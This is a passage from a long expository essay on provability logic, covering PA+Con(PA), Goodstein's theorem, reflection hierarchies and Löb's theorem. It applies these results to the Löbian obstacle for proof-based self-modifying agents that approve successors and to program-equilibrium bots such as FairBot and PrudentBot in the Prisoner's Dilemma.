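Some theorems of PA also have far shorter proofs in PA+1. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of PA has a proof of some length n in PA+1, while its shortest proof in PA has more than f(n) symbols. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed this in 1971 by considering sentences of the form "Con(PA) or ψ". PA+1 proves every such sentence in a line or two. PA proves it exactly when PA+¬Con(PA) proves ψ. If each of these sentences that PA proves had a PA proof of at most f(n) symbols, a program could decide whether PA+¬Con(PA) proves ψ by checking every PA proof up to that length. No such program exists, because no consistent extension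 of PA is decidable. These examples are artificial, and the argument gives no reason to expect shorter proofs in everyday number theory.

### Why PA+1 does not trust PA's Σ1 theorems

The argument for Π1 sentences does not work for Σ1 sentences. Suppose PA proved that some program halts, when in fact it runs forever. No calculation would reveal the mistake, and PA would be inconsistent only if it also proved that the program runs forever. That is a Π1 sentence, which PA might not prove even though it is true. A consistent theory can therefore prove false Σ1 sentences, as PA+¬Con(PA) does.

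A single instance shows that PA+1 cannot rule this out for PA. Let φ be □⊥, which is a Σ1 sentence. Trusting PA about φ means accepting

□□⊥ → □⊥,

which is equivalent to ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥, or Con(PA) → Con(PA+1). PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom. If it also proved this implication, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

Each later theory PA+n in the sequence fails in the same way, on the sentence with n boxes in front of ⊥. The assumption that all of PA's Σ1 theorems are true would prove Con(PA+n) for every n, so no single PA+n proves that assumption. Beklemishev (2023), in *Reflection algebras and conservativity spectra*, writes Rₙ(T) for the statement that every Σn theorem of T is true, where a larger n allows more alternations between "for every number" and "for some number". Con(T) is R₀(T), the weakest of these statements, and the assumption about PA's Σ1 theorems is R₁(PA).

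PA+1 also has a model in which trust in Σ1 theorems fails. Since PA+1 is consistent and does not prove Con(PA+1), some model M satisfies PA, ¬□⊥ and □□⊥. No element of M satisfies the formula for coding a PA proof of ⊥, but some element satisfies the formula for coding a PA proof of □⊥. Combining this "proof" with the axiom ¬□⊥ gives a "proof" of ⊥ from PA+1, so the sentence "PA+1 is inconsistent" is true in M even though M satisfies every axiom of PA+1.

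The element that codes a proof of □⊥ in M is nonstandard, because PA is sound and so does not prove □⊥. M corresponds to world 1 of the chain, where □□⊥ is true and □⊥ is false. The model of PA+¬Con(PA) described earlier corresponds to world 0.

### Goodstein's theorem

Many mathematical theorems have the form "this process always stops," and Con(PA) does not help prove them. The best-known example is due to Reuben Goodstein. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents, and the exponents of those exponents, also written in base 2. Each step raises the base by one wherever it appears and then subtracts 1. For example, 34 in base 3 is 3³ + 3·2 + 1. Replacing every 3 by 4 gives 4⁴ + 4·2 + 1 = 265, and subtracting 1 gives 264.

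Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits. Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces the base at each step with ω, the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, and no sequence of them can decrease forever. Both 34 written in base 3 and 265 written in base 4 become ω^ω + ω·2 + 1, so changing the base doesn't change the ordinal. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller, so the process must end.

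Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen 2014) recounts that Goodstein came close to this result himself. In his 1942 manuscript, he claimed that number theory could not prove the theorem. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that Goodstein's version concerned arbitrary rules for raising the base, which the language of first-order arithmetic cannot express, and Goodstein deleted the claim. A version restricted to simple computable rules would have been expressible, and its unprovability would have followed fairly directly from work Gerhard Gentzen published in the 1930s.

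PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem because the sequences take too long to reach 0. Let g(m) be the number of steps the sequence starting at m takes to reach 0. Goodstein's theorem implies that a program which computes g by running the sequence always halts. A function is called provably total in PA if PA proves that some program computing it halts on every input. There is a limit to how fast such functions grow. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) describes a family of faster and faster growing functions, one for each ordinal below the ordinal ε₀. For every provably total function, some member of the family eventually overtakes it. The function g grows too fast to be provably total.

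Adding a true Π1 axiom does not raise this limit. Freund gives the argument in terms of formulas, but it can also be stated with programs. Suppose that π is a true Π1 sentence and that PA+π proves that a program P halts on every input. A new program can run P while searching for a counterexample to π, and stop and output 0 if it finds one. PA alone proves that the new program always halts, because it can prove that P halts if π holds and that the search succeeds if π fails. Since π is true, the search never succeeds, and the new program computes the same function as P. That function is therefore already provably total in PA.

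If PA+1 proved Goodstein's theorem, then g would be provably total in PA+1 and hence in PA, which it is not. The same argument applies to every PA+n, and even to PA with all true Π1 sentences added, because any single proof uses only finitely many of them. It also applies to the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, which is unprovable in PA for a similar reason. Since PA can derive Con(PA) from Goodstein's theorem, the theorem is strictly stronger than the added axiom.

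Freund also found a mathematical principle that behaves much more like the consistency statements. The principle is that every set of finite binary trees that a program can enumerate contains finitely many trees such that every tree in the set has one of them embedded in it. PA with this principle added proves Con(PA+n) for every n, but it proves no Π1 sentence beyond those the theories PA+n prove between them, and it has no new provably total functions.

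### Trust with free variables

PA+Rfn(PA), which adds the soundness schema to PA, does prove Goodstein's theorem. For each particular m, PA proves that the sequence starting from m reaches 0. PA can also prove the general statement that it has such a proof for every m. Gentzen showed that PA proves induction up to each fixed ordinal below ε₀, and each Goodstein sequence needs only one such ordinal. PA can formalise that result. So if φ(m) means that the sequence from m reaches 0, PA proves

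∀m □φ(m),

where the m inside the box stands for the numeral of m. The soundness schema supplies ∀m (□φ(m) → φ(m)), and ∀m φ(m) follows. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved in 1968 that adding this schema to PA is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀ itself.

The variable m is essential. Suppose we add □φ → φ only for sentences φ, which have no free variables. If PA proves φ, then it already proves □φ → φ. If PA does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence that implies □φ → φ. So PA with the restricted schema proves nothing that PA with all true Π1 sentences doesn't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* shows, and it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. By Goryachev's theorem, every Π1 sentence it does prove is already a theorem of some PA+n.

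The step from "PA proves every instance" to "every instance holds" also matters in a recent argument about what consistency means. PA proves each of the sentences "0 does not code a proof of ⊥", "1 does not code a proof of ⊥", and so on, and it can prove that it proves them all. If n does not code such a proof, a calculation confirms this, and if n does, then PA is inconsistent and proves everything. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that "PA is consistent" means this series of sentences. On his view, PA proves its own consistency, and Gödel's theorem shows only that PA does not prove the stronger sentence Con(PA).

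Even if one accepts that reading of "consistent", PA+1 is not redundant. The series excludes proofs of ⊥ one at a time, but we need Con(PA) to prove ¬□φ, because that requires excluding them all at once.

Authors writing about agents use the name "PA+1" for different theories. Barasz and colleagues mean PA+Con(PA), as here. Yudkowsky's post *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, from 19 August 2008, uses it for PA plus the soundness schema, "anything provable in PA is true". Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff later used the name this way in their work on agents that build successors. The schema in the 2008 post covers only sentences, but some papers also include formulas with free variables.

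The name can therefore refer to three theories of increasing strength. The first adds only Con(PA), which lets one infer φ from □φ for every Π1 sentence φ, but not for every Σ1 sentence. The second adds the schema for sentences, which allows this inference for any particular sentence. The third allows free variables in the schema, so the inference covers infinitely many instances at once, and it is the only one of the three that proves Goodstein's theorem.

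### A theory that contains its own consistency

None of these additions gets around Löb's theorem, which applies to PA+1 exactly as it applies to PA. Here □₁φ means "PA+1 proves φ". This box satisfies the same three conditions as the old one, so the same twelve-line proof shows that if PA+1 proves □₁φ → φ, then PA+1 proves φ. Unlike PA, PA+1 proves □π → π for every Π1 sentence π, but it proves □₁π → π only for the Π1 sentences that it already proves. Proving □₁π → π for every Π1 sentence π requires Con(PA+1), which is an axiom of PA+2.

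One might hope to avoid this endless sequence by defining a theory T whose axioms are those of PA plus the statement that T itself is consistent. The definition looks circular, but the diagonal lemma makes sense of it. The lemma gives a sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ Con(PA+D),

and we can let T be PA+D. T has D as an axiom, so it proves Con(T). By Gödel's second theorem, T is inconsistent.

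Löb's theorem applies directly to ¬D. PA+D is inconsistent exactly when PA proves ¬D, so Con(PA+D) is ¬□¬D. Since D is equivalent to Con(PA+D), ¬D is equivalent to □¬D. Sentences equivalent to their own provability are called Henkin sentences, and Löb showed that PA proves all of them. PA therefore proves ¬D, so the axiom that was supposed to express T's reliability is false.

PA+1 differs from T in what its extra axiom refers to. Con(PA) is a true statement about PA, whose axioms we fixed before adding anything, while D is about a theory that includes D itself. Yudkowsky's 2008 post makes the same contrast between PA+1, in his sense, and a theory he calls Self-PA, which adds to PA the axioms that whatever Self-PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem, Self-PA proves every sentence.

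### Continuing past every finite stage

We can combine the axioms of all the theories PA+n into a single sound theory, PA+ω. Gödel's theorem applies to it too, so we can add Con(PA+ω) to get PA+(ω+1), and continue from there. Alan Turing studied such extensions in work published in 1939.

The sentence Con(PA+ω), added at stage ω+1, has to refer to the axioms of PA+ω through a program that lists them, and many programs list the same axioms. Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that the description "add the consistency of everything so far" does not determine which theory we get. Turing found that for any true Π1 sentence, there is a way to list the axioms so that stage ω+1 proves it.

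The proof uses a theory like the inconsistent T above. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains it for the case where the Π1 sentence says that a machine M runs forever. A program lists the axioms of PA+ω while simulating M. If M ever halts, the program adds one more axiom, which states that the theory the program lists is consistent. Since M runs forever, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA+ω. But PA can prove that if M halted, the listed theory would contain its own consistency statement and so would be inconsistent. Adding the consistency of the listed theory as an axiom therefore lets us prove that M runs forever.

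This proof does not need the earlier consistency axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that starts from PA alone and uses a description of its axioms that would add 0 = 1 if the Π1 sentence had a counterexample. To know that the new theory is sound, one must already know that the sentence is true. Turing recognised this and called the theorem "of no value" as a method of proof. Using it to prove Fermat's last theorem, for example, would require assuming Fermat's last theorem when choosing how to describe the axioms.

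Turing had hoped that stronger versions of the method would also reach sentences beyond Π1. Iterating Con or the soundness schema for sentences never does, because both stay within PA plus all true Π1 sentences, however far one continues. In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that iterating the schema with free variables reaches every true sentence of arithmetic. The original proof is so difficult that few people know it, and *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) gives two new ones. The circularity remains, since recognising that one has chosen a suitable listing is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true. Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that with some other listings, one can iterate the same schema through all the computable ordinals and still miss some true Π1 sentences, as noted in the mailing-list post *Consistency of formal systems*.

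With the standard notation for ordinals below ε₀, iterated consistency is a useful measure of a theory's strength. Primitive recursive arithmetic is much weaker than PA, but according to *A Note on Iterated Consistency* (2017), adding consistency statements to it for every stage below ε₀ gives a theory that proves exactly the same Π1 sentences as PA. One might conjecture that continuing along natural notations for larger ordinals would eventually prove every true Π1 sentence, without building the answer into the listing of stages. Walsh explains that nobody can yet state this conjecture precisely, because no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural notation.

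## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot vouch for its equal, and what Con(PA) changes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what happens when an agent that acts only on proofs considers building another agent of the same kind. They called these "tiling" agents because each one approves the construction of a very similar one, so the design repeats like tiles. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post announcing a draft of their paper, Yudkowsky wrote that the most straightforward version of the design runs into a difficulty of the kind Gödel discovered, which he and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle.

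### A parent inspects its successor

Return to the agent from the opening section that is deciding whether to switch on a successor B, which has the same goal G and also acts only on PA proofs. Call the agent A. For each action b open to B, A would like to argue as follows:

1. If B does b, then B has found a PA proof of b → G.
2. If PA proves b → G, then b → G is true.
3. Therefore, if B does b, G is achieved.

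Step 1 follows from B's program. We assume separately that if B finds no proof, it does nothing and no harm results. Step 2 is an instance of the soundness schema for PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this instance only if PA already proves b → G.

A has to decide before it knows what B will do, so it needs step 2 for every action open to B, including the bad ones. B will only take an action b if a PA proof of b → G exists, and A could find the same proof. But for an action that would defeat the goal, A generally has no proof of b → G, and therefore no proof of step 2 either. A would instead have to show that B will not do b. To do that, it would have to show that B never finds a proof of b → G, and PA proves no sentence of the form ¬□φ.

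A could avoid this by running B's search itself until B settles on some other action, but then A would have done all of B's work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out by requiring that a parent be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If the parent could predict every action, the successor would hardly be smarter than the parent, and there would be little reason to build it.

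The obstacle also arises for agents that maximise expected utility instead of pursuing a single all-or-nothing goal. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe such an agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. It has a default action and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent follows the suggestion if the proof checks out and otherwise takes the default action. Anyone who believes the theory's theorems are true can see that this agent does at least as well as its default.

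We would like the agent to use the same argument about a successor with the same design. Fallenstein and Soares assume the agent knows everything it needs to about its surroundings and the successor's program, so the only missing premise is that the theory's theorems are true. If the theory did prove the required statement about itself, Löb's theorem would imply that it also proves every possible action to be at least as good as the successor's default. The agent would then believe that the default is the worst possible choice, which we don't want.

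### Each generation is weaker

A parent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Fallenstein and Soares start with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and call it T₀. Each theory Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the soundness schema for Tₙ, with free variables. An agent using T₇ can prove that whatever a T₆ agent proves is true, so it can safely rewrite itself to use T₆. It can then rewrite itself to use T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites it uses ZFC, and this argument cannot justify another rewrite.

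Starting higher does not remove the limit. We can combine all the theories Tₙ into a theory T_ω, which proves the soundness schema for each Tₙ but not for itself. An agent using T_ω can approve a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, or any other Tₙ, but once it has chosen n, its successors have only n rewrites left. The tower continues past T_ω with theories indexed by larger ordinals, and each successor's ordinal must be smaller than its parent's. Since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, every chain of successors is finite, although an agent that starts at an infinite ordinal can put off deciding how long the chain will be.

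The successors also become less capable. If the tower starts from PA instead of ZFC, the first theory above PA is PA+Rfn(PA), which proves Goodstein's theorem. A parent using this theory can act on a plan that works only if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Its PA successor cannot justify the same plan, because PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem.

Two agents with different consistent theories cannot avoid the descent by vouching for each other. Suppose theory S proves Con(T) and theory T proves Con(S). T's proof of Con(S) is a finite object, so S can prove that it exists. From Con(T), S can also derive that T's Π1 theorems are true. Con(S) is a Π1 sentence, so S proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem S is inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that the argument extends to circles of any length.

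Harvey Friedman, Smorynski and Solovay showed that a program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the consistency of the next. These theories do not follow the ordinals, and constructing them generally takes self-reference or some other trick. No such trick helps a parent that needs the full soundness schema, at least if all the theories are sound. The schema implies that the next theory's Σ2 theorems are true, where a Σ2 sentence has the form "for some x, every y passes a mechanical check". Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of theories whose Σ2 theorems are all true and each of which proves this of the next. Whether the descent can be avoided therefore depends on how much the parent needs to prove about the next theory.

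### What the model is for

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not predict that the obstacle would stop anyone from building a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky writes that the paper is very far from describing how a realistic AI would work. He compares it to describing a program that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which is a long way from Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who could not describe even the unlimited program would be too confused about chess to have any hope of building a real one. He adds that nobody can be sure the same is true of self-modifying agents.

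Yudkowsky's reason for using proofs is that errors accumulate. If each of 100 successive self-modifications carried an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of surviving all of them would be only about 37%. Testing a new version on sample problems leaves some risk every time. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the risk does not grow with the number of proofs. He also expects early self-modifications to happen inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough to make proofs about it feasible. He does not expect first-order logic to describe most of the world outside the chip well.

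One commenter doubted that any of this would be relevant, and saw no reason to expect more from theorems about provers than from theorems that model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions. The commenter argued that with perhaps ten billion equally plausible models, work on any one would probably be wasted, and that it might be better to wait until people know what advanced AI looks like. Yudkowsky replied that he would be interested in a paper about an economy that builds another economy while preserving its basic prices. He thought any precise model was useful at this stage, because people could then state exactly what it failed to capture. He gave the example of separating suggesting an action from verifying it, which works for proofs because a proof stays valid when new information arrives, whereas a probability may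 change.

This defence is a reason to study the model, but it does not show that agents that weigh evidence face the same obstacle. The theorem applies to agents that need a proof before they may act, and at least one well-known design for a self-improving AI had this requirement.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* describes a program, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can rewrite any part of its own code and does so as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code and the utility function it is supposed to maximise. Schmidhuber (2005) says its rewrites are globally optimal relative to Gödel's limits on provability. He does not think these limits should worry us, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either".

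Fallenstein and Soares argue that the limits matter more than this suggests. Suppose a Gödel machine considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine that checks proofs in the same theory. To justify this in the natural way, the original machine must show that the new one's future rewrites will be useful, but it knows only that the new one will have proofs that they are. It therefore faces the Löbian obstacle, unless it restricts itself to successors with weaker theories.

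A Gödel machine also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is. If it does not rewrite itself now, it continues as a Gödel machine with the same theory. If that theory were inconsistent, the machine might later accept any policy, including, by luck, the best possible one, and it cannot rule this out.

Schmidhuber's remark about humans is not a good answer to the first problem. People who trust ZFC would readily replace one ZFC-based machine with a slightly faster one, because they believe that whatever the new machine proves will be true. The original machine cannot use this reason, because it has ZFC's axioms but not the assumption that they are sound. Adding that assumption helps it approve machines that use plain ZFC, but it then has the same problem with machines that use the enlarged theory.

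Some improvements don't require this kind of trust. If the machine replaces a routine with another that provably gives the same outputs, it can compare the two programs directly, without asking whether anyone's conclusions are true. The obstacle matters when the new version will reach conclusions that the old one has not checked. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes working software that accepts changes to itself only with a machine-checked proof. The rule for accepting changes can also change, but only with approval from one level up.

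### Goals for which consistency is enough

The soundness schema covers every sentence of arithmetic, but the parent needs it only for sentences of the form b → G. If these are all simple enough, the parent may need to assume only that the successor's theory is consistent.

This works when the goal is that some bad event never happens. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives the example "do not destroy the world". If the world behaves like a computer program, a finite calculation settles whether it still exists at time t. The goal is that the answer is yes for every t, which is a Π1 sentence. A finite calculation also settles whether B does b within some fixed time, so b → G is Π1 as well. PA+1 proves that all of PA's Π1 theorems are true, so a parent using PA+1 can carry out step 2 for every action at once and approve a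 successor that uses PA.

Adding Con(PA) is not enough when the goal is that some good event happens eventually. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. This goal is Σ1, and so is b → G, and PA+1 does not prove that PA's Σ1 theorems are true.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a machine goes through all PA proofs in order and presses a button if it finds a proof of ⊥. Nothing else can press the button. A successor B uses PA and has unlimited time to search for proofs. Its only possible action, b, is to switch the machine on. If B's goal is that the button is never pressed, B does b exactly when PA proves b → ¬□⊥. If its goal is that the machine eventually presses the button, B does b exactly when PA proves b → □⊥.

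In both cases b depends on a proof about b itself. But b occurs only inside a box on the right-hand side, so we can work out its values one world at a time on the chain used earlier for Gödel's and Henkin's sentences.

| B's goal | Claim | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no press, ever | B switches the machine on | true | false | false | false |
| no press, ever | if B does so, it achieves its goal | false | true | true | true |
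| a press at some time | B switches the machine on | true | true | false | false |
| a press at some time | if B does so, it achieves its goal | true | false | true | true |

PA+1 proves a claim of this kind if the claim is true at world 1 and at every later world. So a PA+1 parent can approve B if the goal is that no press ever happens, but not if the goal is that a press happens at some time. A PA parent cannot approve B in either case, because PA proves only claims that are true at every world.

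World 1 corresponds to the nonstandard model M described earlier, in which PA is consistent but seems to prove □⊥. In that model, B "finds" a proof that the machine will press the button and switches it on, but the machine never presses the button. In reality, PA is sound, so B never switches the machine on with either goal. The PA+1 parent is right to trust B, but it cannot prove this for the second goal.

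PA+2 would be enough for this machine, but it fails if we change the machine to press the button when it finds a PA proof of □⊥ instead of ⊥. Each PA+n fails for some machine in this series. To approve a PA successor with any Σ1 goal, without knowing what machines the successor will come across, the parent must assume that all of PA's Σ1 theorems are true. Łełyk and Walsh note that this is equivalent to assuming that PA is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. It also guarantees that PA's Π2 theorems are true. These state that for every x some y passes a mechanical check, which would cover a goal such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

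A deadline avoids the problem in many practical cases. A finite calculation can settle whether somebody presses the button before noon, so a PA+1 parent can treat that goal like a Π1 goal. The problem affects only goals with no time limit.

For such goals, the lack of trust can even be useful. Suppose that each day the button agent can either press the button or leave everything, including its own program, unchanged until the next day. If it fully trusted its future self, it could argue that tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting is fine, so the press will come eventually. It would then wait, and because every day is the same, it would wait forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian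 obstacle must not reintroduce this paradox. The finite tower avoids it, because an agent that starts with T₇ can use the argument only seven times.

### Three generations, then none

Suppose a parent uses PA+3 and wants some bad event never to happen. Con(PA+2) is an axiom of PA+3, so the parent can infer that every Π1 theorem of PA+2 is true and can approve a successor that uses PA+2.

The successor might act by switching on an agent of its own. The parent does not have to examine that agent, because the successor will switch it on only after proving in PA+2 that doing so keeps the bad event from happening. That claim is again a Π1 sentence, which the parent can trust. The PA+2 agent can approve an agent that uses PA+1, and that agent can approve one that uses PA, so the original parent has three generations of successors.

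The PA agent can still act for itself, but it cannot approve another PA agent. PA proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms, so the agent could approve a successor that uses only such a set. That successor would be weaker than the PA agent, so each generation would still be weaker than the one before.

Each generation loses less proving power here than in the tower built with the soundness schema. PA+3 proves more Π1 sentences than PA, such as Con(PA+2), but the two theories have the same provably total functions, so neither a PA+3 parent nor its PA great-grandchild can prove Goodstein's theorem. The number of generations is still finite, even if the sequence continues to PA+ω and beyond, because each successor's theory has a smaller ordinal index and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An endless line of successors requires a different arrangement of theories,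 such as the one Fallenstein constructs.

### Acting on "if I am consistent"

One could change the agent's rule for acting instead of giving it a stronger theory. This idea came up in a discussion of LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, which MIRI published in March 2015. A LessWrong reader agreed that an agent cannot prove its successor reliable, but suggested that it could perhaps prove that *if* its own decisions are reliable, so are its successor's. The reader asked whether that wasn't enough for practical purposes, and pointed out that it makes sense even when the successor is an exact copy.

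LaVictoire understood this as a proposal to act on whatever follows from the assumption that one's own formal system is consistent. He answered that a system that assumes its own consistency is inconsistent, and that an agent using it would fall for self-fulfilling prophecies. Another commenter objected that the reader had proposed changing the agent's criterion for acting, not having it use a theory that assumes its own consistency. Under the new criterion, the agent would take an action if it could prove that its own consistency implies the action is good. The reader confirmed this.

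Whether LaVictoire's objection applies depends on what the "I" in "if I am consistent" refers to. Suppose it refers to PA, the theory in which the agent looks for proofs. The agent then does an action a when it finds a PA proof of

Con(PA) → (a → G).

By the deduction theorem, PA proves this exactly when PA+Con(PA) proves a → G. So the agent takes exactly the actions that an agent using PA+1 could justify. PA+1 is sound, and there are no self-fulfilling prophecies.

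Now suppose "I" refers to everything the agent is prepared to act on, including the conclusions that depend on the assumption. The assumption is then a sentence D equivalent to Con(PA+D). As shown earlier, PA refutes D, so it proves D → (a → G) for every action a, however harmful. An agent with this criterion would take the first action it considered. LaVictoire warned about this failure, but it does not affect the criterion that uses Con(PA).

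That criterion improves on plain PA. If the goal is Π1, the agent can approve a successor that acts on ordinary PA proofs, even though both search for proofs from the same axioms. But it cannot approve a successor that also uses the new criterion. Such a successor does b when PA proves Con(PA) → (b → G). Even if b → G is a Π1 sentence, this longer sentence generally is not. It is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent, or b → G", and a consistent theory could prove it by wrongly proving its own inconsistency. To exclude that, the agent would need Con(PA+1), but its criterion allows it to assume only Con(PA).

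An agent can easily prove "if my conclusions are reliable, so are my copy's". But the agent now acts on the theorems of PA+1, while its premise is only about PA. If it added the premise that PA+1 is consistent, it would be acting on the theorems of PA+2. Each new premise allows one more generation of successors, just as each new axiom did.

The reader also suggested making the premise about a version of the agent with unlimited computing resources. A commenter replied that the agents in this model already have unlimited resources, and that consistency depends only on a theory's axioms and rules. The reader answered that a prover with limited time might never reach a contradiction even if its theory is inconsistent. This is true, and PA can even prove that it contains no contradiction shorter than, say, a million symbols, because only finitely many proofs are that short. But this gives only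 limited trust, because ruling out short contradictions rules out only disasters that happen early enough. If a successor wrongly proves that a bad event never happens, the contradiction appears only in a proof long enough to describe the world up to that event.

"Reliable" could also mean more than consistent. If the agent may use any instances of PA's soundness schema as premises, then by the deduction theorem it acts on the theorems of PA plus that schema. It can then approve a successor that acts on PA proofs and whose goal is for somebody to press the button eventually. To approve an agent with its own criterion, it would need the soundness schema for the enlarged theory, but by Löb's theorem the enlarged theory proves only the instances whose conclusions it already proves.

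## How Löb's theorem lets programs cooperate, and why one of them needs PA+Con(PA)

The parent agent in the previous section needed □φ → φ for sentences φ that it had not proved, and Löb's theorem ruled this out. But suppose a program takes an action whenever it finds a proof that it will, and let φ be the statement that it takes the action. Then PA can prove □φ → φ from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves φ. Programs can use this to cooperate in a game where cooperation normally fails.

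### A Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, the first number is the row player's payoff:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the opponent does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. So both players defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 2.

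Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it chooses. A program's action can then depend on how its opponent would act. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, but so are two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two copies get 2 each, and a player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1.

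CliqueBot is very brittle, because an extra comment in one copy's code is enough to make two copies defect against each other. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee both proposed it in the 1980s. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs could never have recognised each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever ends.

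### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs. Like the agents in earlier sections, their programs have unlimited time. Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y". FairBot, or FB, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects:

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because PA is sound and so has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

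It is much less obvious that FairBot cooperates with another FairBot. Each seems to wait for a proof that the other will cooperate, so people tend to expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, writes that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked, himself included, got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a similar question to about 100 graduate students and faculty, and around 95% expected defection even after discussing it in small groups.

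The two FairBots cooperate. Substituting FB for X in the definition gives FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB), which makes FB(FB) a Henkin sentence. PA proves □FB(FB) → FB(FB) from FairBot's program, so by Löb's theorem it proves FB(FB). Vladimir Slepnev found this argument.

The argument treats the two programs as one, but it also works for two FairBots with different code, so it doesn't rely on CliqueBot's trick. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

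| PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|
| □B → A and □A → B | the two programs |
| □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B | a proof of both gives a proof of each |
| □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B | the two lines above |
| A ∧ B | Löb's theorem |

The proof uses only the fact that each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does. The programs can be written in different languages and search for proofs from different axioms. Suppose one FairBot uses PA+Con(PA) and the other uses PA+¬Con(PA). These theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, so each program will find any proof in PA. The first line of the table still holds, and the two programs cooperate.

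Mutual defection would also be consistent with each FairBot's goal. They cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. A program with the opposite rule, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, defects against its own copy by the same argument.

Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. Each gets 2, and a player could get 3 only by submitting a program that exploits FairBot, which no program can do.

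### PrudentBot and its second test

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues disagree with people who would consider this a virtue. They compare it to going out with a cold and infecting one's friends to repay the virus for not having mutated into something worse. The virus does not predict what its host will do, so the host has no reason to repay it.

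Their solution is PrudentBot, or PB. It cooperates with X if two searches both succeed:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second test is meant to exclude opponents that cooperate with everyone. By the deduction theorem, PA+1 proves a sentence ψ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → ψ. We can therefore write the whole rule with PA's box, using DB for DefectBot:

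PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

The second test depends on how each opponent treats DefectBot. The claim that DefectBot cooperates is equivalent to ⊥, so FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥. Against DefectBot, the first half of PrudentBot's rule also becomes □⊥ and the second half is trivially true, so PB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥. Both programs defect against DefectBot because PA is consistent, but proving that they defect requires PA+1.

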